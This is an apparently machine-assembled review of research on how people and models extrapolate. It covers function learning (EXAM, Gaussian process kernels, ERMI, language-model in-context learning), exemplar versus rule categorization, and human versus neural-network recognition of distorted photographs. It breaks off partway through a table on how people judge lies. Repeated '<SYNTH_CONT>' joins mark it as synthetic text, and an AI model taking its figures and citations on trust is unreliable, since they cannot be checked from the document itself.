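The dieter who prefers a food with no calories to any food eaten so far is extrapolating. Psychologists have studied extrapolation most closely in function-learning tasks, where the answer is an amount instead of a label. A person sees pairs of lengths or numbers, one pair at a time, and learns to predict the second from the first. Experimenters learn more from an amount than from a label. Someone might call both a huge vessel and an ordinary one a bowl, but a predicted length shows how far the person thinks a trend continues.

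### Bars on a screen

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, taught 108 students at Purdue University how the dose of an invented substance affects arousal. On each trial, a horizontal bar showed the dose on a scale from 0 to 100. The student filled in a second bar to predict the level of arousal, on a scale from 0 to 250, and then saw the correct answer on a third bar. A third of the students learned a straight line (y = 2.2x + 30), a third learned an exponential curve that rises more and more slowly, and a third learned a quadratic curve that peaks at a dose of 50 and then falls (y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12).

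The 200 training trials used only doses between 30 and 70. The students then predicted arousal without feedback for 15 new doses inside that range, 15 below it and 15 above it.

By the end of training, the students' predictions were off by 2.4 units on average. For new doses inside the trained range they were off by 3.2, so interpolation was almost as accurate as practice. Outside the range, the students gave answers well beyond any they had learned, and in the right direction, but they made larger errors. At both ends, their answers were too low for the straight line and too high for both curves.

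The errors on the curves are roughly what we would expect if people continue a trend in a straight line. For the quadratic curve, the correct answers in training lay between 177 and 210. At doses of 1 and 99, the curve drops to about 10. A straight line continuing the curve's slope from the edge of the training range would drop only to 80. Students who extrapolated at both ends averaged 63 at the low extreme and 81 at the high one.

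The low answers for the straight line are harder to explain. At a dose of 99 the correct answer is 248 and the scale stops at 250, so an unsure student had much more room to err downwards than upwards. The scale's limit can't explain the low answers at small doses, where the correct answer is about 32. Kwantes and Neal found in 2006 that people tend to expect a line to pass through zero, which would pull the answers down there.

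Students who trained on eight doses, repeated many times, extrapolated much like those who saw 50. In a second experiment, 24 students learned about a plant hormone and plant height. The instructions said only to learn each pair and didn't mention any relationship, but the students extrapolated the quadratic curve almost exactly as the first group had.

The averages hide some differences between people. Every student who learned the straight line or the exponential curve extrapolated in the right direction. Of the 36 who learned the quadratic curve, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five only at the low end, and two at neither. Those two gave nearly the same answer, one they had learned in training, for every dose beyond the trained range. Their performance in training and interpolation did not distinguish them from the other students.

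### Three ways to answer at 90

Suppose a learner has seen y = 2x for x from 30 to 70 and must predict y at x = 90. The correct answer is 180.

A rule learner works out the relationship itself, for example by adjusting the numbers in y = a + bx until they fit the pairs, and gives 180. DeLosh and colleagues tested two such models, which could also fit curves.

The associative-learning model, ALM, is an exemplar model adapted to amounts. It has a row of units for the possible inputs and another for the possible responses. An input of x activates each input unit according to its closeness to x:

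activation of unit i = e^(−γ(x − xᵢ)²)

Here xᵢ is the value the unit stands for, and γ sets how quickly activation falls with distance. During training, feedback strengthens the links between the active input units and the units for the correct response. The model's answer to a new input is the average of the responses, weighted by their activation. At x = 90, the nearest trained input is 70, whose response is 140. No trained response is higher, so ALM also gives about 140. DeLosh and colleagues tried many settings of γ and the learning rate, but none produced nearly as much extrapolation as the students showed.

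The extrapolation-association model, EXAM, learns in the same way as ALM but answers differently. It retrieves the response to the nearest trained input and the responses to that input's neighbours, then continues the slope between them. If the training inputs were 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, the calculation is

answer = 140 + (140 − 120)/(70 − 60) × (90 − 70) = 180

EXAM gives the same answer as the rule here because the relationship is linear and the pairs are perfectly learned. It also accounts for people's low answers when learning is imperfect. Inputs at the ends of the range are learned more slowly because they benefit from feedback on neighbours on only one side, while inputs in the middle benefit from both sides. Suppose the learned response is 138 instead of 140 for an input of 70, and 58 instead of 60 for an input of 30. EXAM then gives 174 at x = 90 and 14 at x = 10, both six units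 too low.

Of the four models, EXAM came closest to the students' answers. The rule models either reproduced the correct relationship too accurately or made errors in different places from the students. EXAM reproduces the students' errors on the curves because it continues a slope and ignores the bend. Its explanation of their low answers on the straight line is less convincing, because it needed a slower learning rate for that condition. With one setting for all three relationships, the underestimates disappeared.

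DeLosh and colleagues suggest that people differ in how often they use the slope. On y = 2x, someone who always used it would give 180 at x = 90, someone who never did would give 140, and someone who used it half the time would average 160.

### Flat answers from people who know the rule

Researchers have often taken good extrapolation as a sign that someone learned a rule, and flat extrapolation as a sign that they memorised examples. In one study by Mark McDaniel and colleagues, people learned a V-shaped relationship from inputs near the point of the V. According to *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, all of them could interpolate, but only some gave answers that kept rising along the arms of the V. *Function estimation* describes evidence that people who extrapolate smoothly also tend to use rules when they learn categories, while those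 who stay near the trained answers tend to rely on remembered exemplars.

Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, tested whether a flat answer means that a person has learned no rule. In their first experiment, 511 people recruited online predicted the size of three bacteria cultures that declined slowly at first and then faster and faster. They learned from eight time points and predicted the next five. Before or after making those predictions, they also chose which of six graphs best showed how the culture developed.

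More than a third of the people whose predictions would have marked them as exemplar learners chose the graph with the correct shape and slope. Guessing would produce that choice about one time in six, and a second experiment indicated that guessing did not explain the result. These people could recognise the rule but did not produce accurate numbers from it, which is plausible because it is hard to calculate the next points of a steepening curve in one's head. The two people who gave flat responses in the quadratic condition may also have known more about the curve than their answers showed, which weakens the inference drawn from them.

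### Several lines at once

EXAM assumes that people draw on a single relationship. Michael Kalish, Stephan Lewandowsky and John Kruschke proposed in 2004 that people instead keep a set of straight lines (a "population of linear experts") and learn which line to use for which inputs. They would learn a curve as a series of short lines. After training on y = 2x, the model behaves like the others that extrapolate. An input of 90 is closest to inputs that the line y = 2x predicted well, so the model uses that line and answers 180.

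The difference appears when the training pairs come from two lines with a gap between them. Suppose y = 2x for inputs from 30 to 45, and y = 2x + 40 for inputs from 55 to 70. At x = 50, the first line gives 100 and the second gives 140. A learner who follows one line or the other will answer 100 or 140, whereas EXAM's average answer is 120. Kalish and colleagues ran an experiment of this type and found that some answers matched one line and some matched the other. Firefighters had shown something similar two years earlier, when they learned one relationship between wind, slope and fire spread for ordinary forest fires and another for fires that crews set on purpose.

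The linear-expert model matches people's predictions less well outside the trained range. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *A rational model of function learning*, cite evidence that its extrapolations differ from people's.

### What a kernel assumes

Lucas and colleagues instead asked what a learner would have to expect in advance for people's answers to be sensible. Infinitely many curves fit any set of pairs, so a learner's predictions beyond those pairs depend on which curves seemed likely to begin with.

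They used Gaussian processes, a statistical method in which a formula called a kernel states how strongly the outputs for two inputs should go together. The method then calculates the most probable output for a new input. If the learner remembers one pair exactly, x₁ and y₁, and would have guessed zero before seeing any data, the prediction is

y = y₁ × k(x, x₁) / k(x₁, x₁)

where k is the kernel. Take the remembered pair to be 70 and 140, and compare two kernels at x = 90.

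| Kernel | Assumption | Prediction at x = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 + x × x₁ | the relationship is a straight line | 180 |
| k = e^(−((x − x₁)/20)²) | outputs are alike only for nearby inputs | 52 |

With the second kernel, a radial basis kernel, the prediction fades back to the initial guess. By x = 130 the prediction is practically zero, and the model is as uncertain as it would be with no data. The straight-line kernel gives 180 from a single pair because it also assumes that the line starts close to zero relative to the size of the numbers.

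The straight-line kernel gives the same predictions as averaging over every possible straight line, weighted by its probability. More generally, every kernel corresponds to a set of expectations about functions, and every such set corresponds to a kernel. Lucas and colleagues conclude that learning a rule and generalising by similarity are two descriptions of one solution. The theories therefore don't conflict as accounts of what people compute, though the researchers say their model does not address the mental processes involved.

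People evidently start out expecting rising straight lines. Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues, in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs by Humans*, review earlier experiments in which people learned rising lines faster than falling ones, and learned relationships that change direction more slowly than either. Even when the true relationship was a curve, people's first answers followed a straight line most closely.

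In 2007, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky revealed these expectations with chains of learners. Each person learned a set of pairs and made predictions, which became the training pairs for the next person. Errors and guesses accumulate along the chain, so later answers depend less on the original data and more on what people expect. The chains tended to end with a rising line through zero, whether they began with a falling line, a U shape or random points.

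Lucas and colleagues therefore built a model that mixes four kernels, for rising lines, falling lines, quadratic curves and other smooth curves. The kernels' initial weights are in the ratio 8 : 1 : 0.1 : 0.01, so rising lines start with 88 per cent of the weight. The researchers also made a version that lets the pairs come from several relationships. Below are the correlations between the models' predictions and the students' average answers outside the trained range in the bar experiment.

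| Model | Straight line | Exponential | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.961 |
| Four kernels, one relationship | 0.996 | 0.971 | 0.513 |
| Four kernels, several relationships | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.957 |

EXAM does slightly better, but the researchers tuned its two settings separately for each relationship, while the Gaussian process models kept the same settings throughout. The correlations are also a lenient test. Any two rising straight lines correlate perfectly, so the first column can't show whether a model's answers are too low, as the students' were. The version with several relationships is a stronger candidate for improving on EXAM, because it also reproduces the split answers in the gap between two lines.

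### Expectations taken from a language model

The weights of 8, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 came from the researchers' knowledge of which relationships people find easy. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) tried to base such expectations on real-world relationships instead. They asked Claude 2, a language model, to name pairs of real quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then to write 20 plausible pairs of values for each. This produced about 10,000 small problems. About 75 per cent of the relationships were linear, 12 per cent exponential, 7 per cent quadratic and 6 per cent periodic. The lines mostly sloped upward and started near zero.

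The researchers then trained a neural network on these problems until it could predict the values in a new problem from that problem's own examples, without further changes to its weights. They call it ERMI, for ecologically rational meta-learned inference. It learned rising lines better than falling ones, as people do. When given examples of a line between 30 and 70, it gave answers that were too low outside that range.

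For a closer test, they used an earlier experiment in which people looked at 24 scatter plots and drew the curve they thought each set of points came from. In one condition the points filled the plot, and in the other they occupied the middle 40 per cent, so people had to extend the curve on both sides. The table gives the average squared difference between the models' predictions and people's drawings. The comparison model was a similar network trained on problems that followed the expectations Lucas and colleagues had written by hand.

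| Condition | ERMI | Hand-written expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| Extrapolation | 0.022 | 0.042 |

ERMI's extrapolation error is about half that of the comparison model. But the researchers did not report comparing it with EXAM or the linear experts on these drawings, and people who can see all the points at once need not remember any of them. Jagadish and colleagues treat the training problems as a sample of how quantities in the world are related, and they checked them against 60 real data sets. However, a language model invented the problems, and because it learns from what people write, they may partly reflect people's expectations. A model trained on them would then match people for a less interesting reason.

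ERMI predicted people's answers better than a language model used directly for the task. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, studied what kinds of function such models tend to predict. They put up to 49 input-output pairs of numbers in a prompt and asked the model for the output at a new input. The main tests used Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The functions came from Gaussian processes with known kernels, so the researchers could compare each model with the best possible predictor. The models' errors were generally close to that predictor's and much smaller than those of a learner that copies the output of the nearest example.

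The researchers then calculated which kernel made the models' predictions most probable. It was a rough kernel, which assumes that outputs vary jaggedly from one input to the next, rather than the smooth radial basis kernel. If the models really expected this, they would extrapolate quite unlike people, because with this kernel a prediction beyond the last example depends only on that example and ignores the slope before it. But the method favours rough kernels, because they spread probability more widely, and it picked them even for simulated learners that used a smooth one. After a correction, smoother kernels sometimes fitted the language models better. Akata and colleagues also drew every input at random from the same range, so most of the new inputs fell between examples. Giving the models doses from 30 to 70 and asking about 90 would test more directly whether they continue a line.

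### Equally sure at any distance

Categories raise the same problem, although the answer is a label and the model's extrapolation shows only in how confident it is. Suppose that a person remembers one example of category A, at 1 on some scale, and one of category B, at 3. With the exponential similarity curve in Nosofsky's model and a sensitivity of 1, the evidence for a new item at x, where x is greater than 3, is e^(−(x − 1)) for A and e^(−(x − 3)) for B. The second is always e² times the first, wherever x is, so

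P(B) = e² / (1 + e²) = 0.88

Here are the probabilities at three distances, along with those from a Gaussian curve, in which similarity falls with the square of the distance.

| New item at | Exponential: P(B) | Gaussian: P(B) | Exponential: total similarity to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.9997 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.00000005 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 1.00 | effectively 0 |

The exponential model gives an item at 200 the same category probabilities as an item at 4, even though the item at 200 is nothing like either example. For the item at 200, the Gaussian model gives one category a probability of almost 1. Even with more examples, the exponential model's probabilities stay constant for items beyond all of them on this scale.

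The last column shows that the model contains the information that the item is strange, but the choice rule discards it by dividing one similarity by the sum of both. One remedy is to add a fixed amount to that sum for "neither". With 0.1 added, P(B) is 0.71 at 4 and practically zero at 20, where "neither" has almost all the probability. An experiment that allows only the answers A and B can't show which version describes people better, because a person who thinks the item belongs to neither still has to choose one.

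### A rule with an exception

In 1998, Michael Erickson and John Kruschke taught people categories that followed a rule but had exceptions, then tested them on new items that were most similar to a known exception. If people classified by the nearest exemplar, they would give such an item the exception's label. According to the summary in *Rule-based extrapolation* (Denton, Kruschke and Erickson, 2008), they extended the rule instead.

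An invented example shows why this is awkward for exemplar models. Bars vary in length and darkness, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Long bars are As, except for one with length 8 and darkness 8, which is a C. The learner also remembers two ordinary As, one with length 8 and darkness 2 and the other with length 7 and darkness 5. If we ignore the short bars, weight both features equally and set the sensitivity to 1, the exemplar model classifies the exception as a C with probability 0.84. It gives the same probability for a new bar with length 10 and darkness 10, for the same reason that an item at 200 got the same answer as one at 4. No change in the attention weights or the overall sensitivity can give the two bars different probabilities, so a model that has learned the exception well must extend it to every bar that is longer and darker.

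Exemplar theorists, including Nosofsky, replied in 2000 to several results that seemed to require rules. They argued that similarity changes as people learn to attend to the features that matter and perhaps become more sensitive to small differences. In one of the disputed experiments, five people learned two categories that differed mostly on one feature and somewhat on another. The best boundary was a sloping line, but all five used one tilted towards a simple rule about the first feature. Gregory Ashby and colleagues took this as a sign that a verbal rule was competing with a more intuitive system. An exemplar model in which people pay more attention to the more useful feature produces the same tilt.

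That is a good answer to Ashby's result, but extra attention alone doesn't solve the problem with the bars. An exemplar model can solve it if the exception has a higher sensitivity, so that its influence fades faster with distance. With a sensitivity of 3 for the C and 1 for the As, the model still classifies the exception as a C with probability 0.84, but the probability for the new bar drops to 0.09. However, this adds an assumption chosen to fit the result. It also comes close to a rule theorist's view that people learn the rule and remember the one bar that breaks it.

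In 2008, Denton and colleagues described rule-like extrapolation as a continuing challenge for exemplar models. But Said and Fischer point to experiments from the early 1990s in which people classified items by their resemblance to earlier ones, even though the experimenters had told them the correct rule in advance. According to *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, people use rules when the items are easy to confuse and exemplars when they are distinct. Bars that differ slightly in length are easy to confuse, so people may rely on rules more when classifying them than when classifying photographs of animals.

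## Distorted photographs: people against neural networks

A photograph can also be very different from the examples that a classifier learned from. People easily recognise a car through a shower of confetti, though few have often seen one that way. A neural network trained only on clear photographs may fail to recognise it. A group at the University of Tübingen in Germany distorted photographs in controlled ways and showed the same pictures to people and to networks. In 2018 people did much better. By 2025 the best networks did better than people on most kinds of distortion, though they still failed on different pictures from the ones people got wrong.

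### Twelve kinds of damage

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, used photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, including over a hundred breeds of dog, but people shown one of these breeds usually just call it a dog. The researchers therefore grouped labels into 16 everyday categories: dog, cat, bird, bear, elephant, car, truck, bicycle, boat, airplane, chair, bottle, knife, oven, clock and keyboard.

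The researchers degraded the pictures in 12 ways, most of them at several strengths. For example, they removed the colour, lowered the contrast, blurred the picture, turned it on its side or added random noise to every pixel. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Most experiments had only five or six participants, but each judged many pictures, for a total of 82,880 trials. Three networks trained on undamaged ImageNet photographs classified pictures with the same damage.

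People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur or rotation. Even when people could hardly make out the pictures, they spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, but the networks increasingly favoured a few. Under strong noise, one network, ResNet-152, labelled almost everything a bottle.

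The researchers then trained new networks on damaged pictures, and each one beat people on the kind of damage it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, which makes every pixel lighter or darker by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, although the researchers compared them only informally. Even networks trained on eight kinds of damage, including one of these two noises, got just 11 to 14 per cent right on the other. Guessing would get 6 per cent right, and a network trained on that other noise got over 70 per cent.

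### A cat with an elephant's skin

Noise and blur destroy fine surface detail, so the networks may have failed because they relied on it. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this idea in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), presented at a conference in 2019. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, apply the same small filters to every part of a picture. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape and the fur both indicate "cat", so a correct label does not show which one the network used.

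To separate them, the researchers repainted pictures of objects with the texture of something else. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people chose a category for each image, after instructions that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then calculated each classifier's shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

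If a network gives the shape's label to 200 images, the texture's label to 600 and some other label to 480, its shape bias is 200/800, or 25 per cent. The measure ignores the 480 other answers, which is a weakness, because a network that gave the shape's label to ten images and some other label to all the rest would have a shape bias of 100 per cent.

People's shape bias was 96 per cent. Among the four networks in the main comparison, it ranged from 17 per cent for VGG-16 to 43 per cent for AlexNet, with ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, at 22 per cent. When ResNet-50 classified the cat with an elephant's skin, it gave "Indian elephant" a share of 64 per cent, and no kind of cat was among its top three labels. The researchers used only objects and textures that all four networks could recognise separately, and the networks' wrong answers matched the texture, so the strangeness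 of the pictures does not fully explain the errors.

To find out where the preference came from, the researchers gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. Shapes mostly survived, but texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent. It was also more accurate on pictures with almost every kind of damage except blur, and came close to people's accuracy, although it had never trained on damaged pictures. However, its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76 to 60 per cent. Training on both sets and then again on the originals brought it back to 77 per cent.

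The same design of network can therefore learn to rely on either shape or texture, depending on its training pictures. Training on ordinary photographs does little to make it learn shape. A network limited to patches nine pixels wide still had the right label among its five best guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary photographs. A version trained and tested on the repainted pictures did so for only 10 per cent. An exemplar model would make the same mistake about the cat if it compared pictures only by texture, because the nearest stored cases would all be elephants.

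### Mistakes on the same pictures

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which compares how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

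expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose that two classifiers each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly, and that they are both right or both wrong on 84.

| | Unrelated errors | Observed |
|---|---|---|
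| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only one right | 32 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |

The expected agreement is 0.68, so κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Each classifier makes 20 errors, and 12 of them are on pictures that the other also gets wrong, compared with four expected by chance. A κ of 0 means that the classifiers' errors coincide only as often as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that both get exactly the same pictures wrong.

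Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when accuracy is high. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two classifiers that are each 95 per cent correct, which will agree on 90.5 per cent of pictures even if their errors are unrelated. But kappa does not record which wrong answer was given. If a person calls a distorted picture of a cat a dog and a network calls it an oven, they count as agreeing because both were wrong. The spread of human answers in CIFAR-10H would distinguish these two mistakes.

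On the cue-conflict images, the average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. The networks had classified those images by texture, so the low figure is unsurprising, but κ between people and ResNet-50 was also close to zero for line drawings. Networks agreed with one another much more than people did. CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.71 with ResNet-50 and only 0.07 with people.

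Small differences in κ mean little in small experiments. If two unrelated classifiers are each 80 per cent correct on 160 pictures, the number of line drawings, their κ will often differ from zero by 0.1 and occasionally by more than 0.15. κ also varies a great deal between pairs of people. In the panel of ten that *More Accurate, Less Human* used, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, with an average of 0.49. A network could therefore be as similar to people as they are to each other and still have a κ far below 1.

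### What the 2021 study found

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. The people gave 85,120 answers, and several people saw each picture, so the researchers could compare errors one picture at a time. Some networks had trained on the usual million photographs and others on as many as 940 million.

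The gap in accuracy between people and networks had nearly closed, and the best networks matched or beat people on most of the 17 sets. One of them was a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Another, Noisy Student, had trained on 300 million pictures and beat people by a large margin overall.

The gap in error consistency between people and networks had not closed. On sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures, people were still more accurate than the networks, and the more accurate networks made more human-like mistakes. On the other 12 sets, networks had overtaken people in accuracy, but the more accurate networks did not make more human-like mistakes than the less accurate ones.

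### Six new kinds of damage

By the 2020s, blur and noise were no longer unfamiliar to the largest networks. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge collection of pictures from the web, and easily found photographs with much the same distortions as those in the standard tests. A network trained on LAION might do well on those tests because its training had included similar distortions.

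The researchers therefore invented six kinds of damage that they thought would be rare even on the web. The mosaic, for example, replaces each part of the picture with small tiles of other photographs that match its colour. They tested 58 vision networks and two multimodal models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accept both pictures and text. Nineteen students judged 600 pictures each, with 2.5 seconds to view each one and a bonus for accuracy. Here are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over five strengths of damage.

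| Damage | Average person | Best person | Best vision network | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 51 | 58 | 54 | 43 |
| Glitches (shifted strips and colours) | 71 | 79 | 78 | 65 |
| Vertical lines | 44 | 55 | 58 | 45 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53 | 63 | 99 | 80 |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 34 | 40 | 81 | 54 |
| Stickers covering the picture | 29 | 36 | 53 | 37 |

Each person saw only two kinds of damage, so the best person in each row is the best of about six people. The best network also changes from row to row. EVA-G, the best single network across all six kinds of damage, averaged 67.5 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the average person and 20 per cent for ResNet-50.

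On the first three kinds of damage in the table, EVA-G and the average person are almost level, at 58 and 55 per cent. On the other three, EVA-G leads by 77 to 39, so a test with a different mix of damage would give a different margin. People beat every network on the strongest version of the vertical lines.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 54 and 50 per cent, better than the average person but worse than the leading vision networks. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to current multimodal models. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models, models that do well on everyday photographs may still do much worse on medical images, charts and screenshots. They also often keep the same answer when moving an object to the other side of the scene changes the correct one. These findings are not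 comparisons with people, who also read medical images badly without training.

### Better than people, or different from them?

In LAION-C, κ between people and networks ranged from about 0 to 0.4, much as in earlier studies. Li and colleagues conclude that the newest networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. The results with stickers independently support this. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92 per cent of the object, yet some networks still identify it, probably from what remains of the background.

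But κ is weaker evidence when one classifier is much more accurate than the other. On the checkerboard pictures, EVA-G was right 97 per cent of the time and the average person 53 per cent. Even if a person missed every picture that EVA-G missed, the two would agree on only 56 per cent of pictures. They would be expected to agree on 53 per cent by chance, so κ could not exceed about 0.06, however similarly they processed the pictures. This probably partly explains why, in the 2021 result, the networks that had overtaken people did not become more consistent with them. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), some researchers have proposed rescaling κ between its lowest and highest possible values to separate it from accuracy.

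Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found that blurring pictures before giving them to a network made its mistakes more human-like. They used a version of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with their captions. Without blurring, its κ with people on the 2021 pictures was 0.28 and its shape bias was 60 per cent. Moderate blurring raised κ to 0.37, but too much blurring lowered it again. Shape bias kept rising as the pictures became more blurred.

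The previous record κ, 0.31, belonged to Imagen, a model that generates images. Some researchers had taken its success as a sign that human vision works by generating images too. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank CLIP's input in the same way, its κ rose to 0.35, higher than Imagen's, although CLIP cannot generate images.

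They argue that blurring works because the eye and early visual system also filter out fine detail, particularly when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. If so, some of the difference in the cue-conflict experiment may come from what reaches the classifier rather than how it classifies. A person who can't see the fine texture of elephant skin in that time has to go by the cat's outline. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since training on repainted pictures also changed the networks' shape bias while the test pictures stayed sharp.

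### Data, training and design

The size of the training set had the largest effect on accuracy in the 2021 study. Ordinary convolutional networks that had trained on hundreds of millions of pictures beat a vision transformer, a more powerful design, that had trained on one million. Some of this advantage must come from familiarity, because larger collections contain more damaged pictures. When Li and colleagues trained a large network further on their own six kinds of damage, its accuracy rose from 45 to 81 per cent on mosaics and from 51 to 94 per cent on vertical lines. But familiarity can't easily explain why the best networks did so well on these new kinds of damage before that extra training.

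Distance from the training examples still matters. In *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025), convolutional networks read charts more accurately than people, except when the test charts differed systematically from the training charts. The networks' errors rose with this difference, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.94. A large, varied training set may help mainly because it leaves fewer pictures far from any training example.

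Training pictures also affect which mistakes a network makes. Geirhos and colleagues suggested in 2021 that networks of different designs make similar mistakes because they find the same shortcuts in the same data, such as the textures in ImageNet. They found that two quite different networks trained on the same photographs agreed more than two copies of the same network did when one was trained on ordinary photographs and the other on repainted ones.

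The number of pictures can't be the whole explanation, though. Noisy Student trained on 300 million pictures and CLIP on 400 million, but CLIP's mistakes were much more like people's. Training a ResNet-50 on CLIP's labels did not make it more robust, and neither did training it on captions using CLIP's method. The researchers concluded that CLIP's success depended on the combination of its training method and its design.

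Changing only the training method usually helped less than its supporters had hoped. Networks trained without labels performed much like those trained with them. One such group, SimCLR, did better on some kinds of noise, but ordinary networks did just as well when trained on pictures cropped, recoloured and blurred in the same way. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for tiny changes designed to fool it, increased shape bias but made networks more vulnerable to other kinds of distortion. Turning a picture on its side, for example, reduced these networks' accuracy by 50 per cent.

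A network's design has some effect of its own. Vision transformers did better than convolutional networks when both were trained on a million pictures, and the transformers did better still when trained on 14 million. But the errors of CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain, did not resemble people's.

Human experience is the hardest influence to measure. People have seen drawings, and they have seen objects in fog, at dusk and through dirty windows. A network trained on clear photographs learns about none of these. However, nobody has seen most of the exact distortions in these experiments, so people must generalise from something else. Researchers can train one network on ordinary pictures and another on repainted ones, but they can't choose what a person sees from birth, so these experiments can't separate what people have learned from how their visual system is built.

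### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that people had too little time to look. The early experiments showed each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by noise, to limit feedback between brain areas, which most of the networks had no equivalent of. Geirhos and colleagues accepted that people might do better with more time. Li and colleagues gave people more than ten times as long, and the average person still did worse than the best networks on every kind of distortion. This answers the objection well for most of their tests, but they used only one viewing time, so we don't know how much the extra time helped.

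People and networks also differ in what they have seen before. In 2018 this favoured people, who had a lifetime of varied viewing, over networks that had seen only clear photographs. Networks trained on images from the web may now have the advantage on the older tests. LAION-C is closer to a fair comparison because its distortions were meant to be new to both people and networks. The students practised on other kinds of distortion so that they would not get used to the test pictures.

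How researchers choose the pictures can decide the result. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a 2016 experiment in which Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or shrank photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. People's accuracy fell by 0.71 on average between the last version they could recognise and the next. Computer programs' accuracy fell by only 0.14, and the researchers concluded that people use features that the programs lack. But when others let a machine choose the crops, the machine had the larger drop and people the smaller one. The sudden drop therefore depends at least partly on whether the pictures were cropped to the limit of what people or a machine could recognise.

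The labels also made the comparison difficult, because the early networks had learned 1,000 of them while people chose among 16, and researchers had to convert one set to the other. In 2018 they added up the probabilities a network gave to all the labels within a category. If a network gives each of 100 dog breeds a probability of 0.003 and "oven" a probability of 0.2, adding makes the answer "dog", by 0.3 to 0.2. By 2020 they were averaging the probabilities instead, which makes the answer "oven". Adding may have exaggerated the early networks' preference for some categories when pictures were heavily distorted, though the researchers found that the number of training pictures in each category did not fully explain this preference.

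The instructions for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided this conversion by listing the 16 categories with examples, such as trout, shark and whale for fish. Most people don't count a whale as a fish, so a model that followed common usage instead of the instructions would lose a point. Such cases are probably rare, because the researchers removed pictures that they thought had ambiguous labels. People would have agreed on the label of nearly every test picture before it was distorted, so a wrong answer means that someone failed to recognise the object, not that they draw the category's boundary in a different place.

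## Lies, threats and unethical research: categories that carry a value judgment

People can know exactly what a speaker said, believed and wanted, and still disagree about whether the remark was a lie. This disagreement matters more than one about how to classify a bookend, because calling a remark a lie usually means criticising the speaker. "Lie", "harm" and "unethical" are value categories, meaning that applying them expresses approval or disapproval. Linguists and psychologists have studied a few value categories with methods they had already used on categories such as "bird" and "furniture".

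### Eight stories about lying

In *Prototype semantics*, Coleman and Kay (1981) proposed that the prototype of the English word "lie" is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of these three elements being present or absent, and gave them to 67 people. Readers said whether the character had lied, with "can't say" as an option, and how sure they were. Coleman and Kay scored the answers from 1 (certainly not a lie) to 7 (certainly a lie).

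| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moe denies eating a cake that he ate | yes | yes | yes | 6.96 |
| A girl pretends to be ill to miss a test, and turns out to be ill | no | yes | yes | 5.16 |
| A guest praises a dismal party, not expecting the hostess to believe him | yes | yes | no | 4.70 |
| A fan gives his boss an excuse he knows the boss won't believe, and it turns out to be true | no | yes | no | 4.61 |
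| A boy hides a trip to the pool hall by naming a shop he wrongly thinks he will pass | yes | no | yes | 3.66 |
| A woman hides a date with her ex-boyfriend by truthfully saying he has been ill | no | no | yes | 3.48 |
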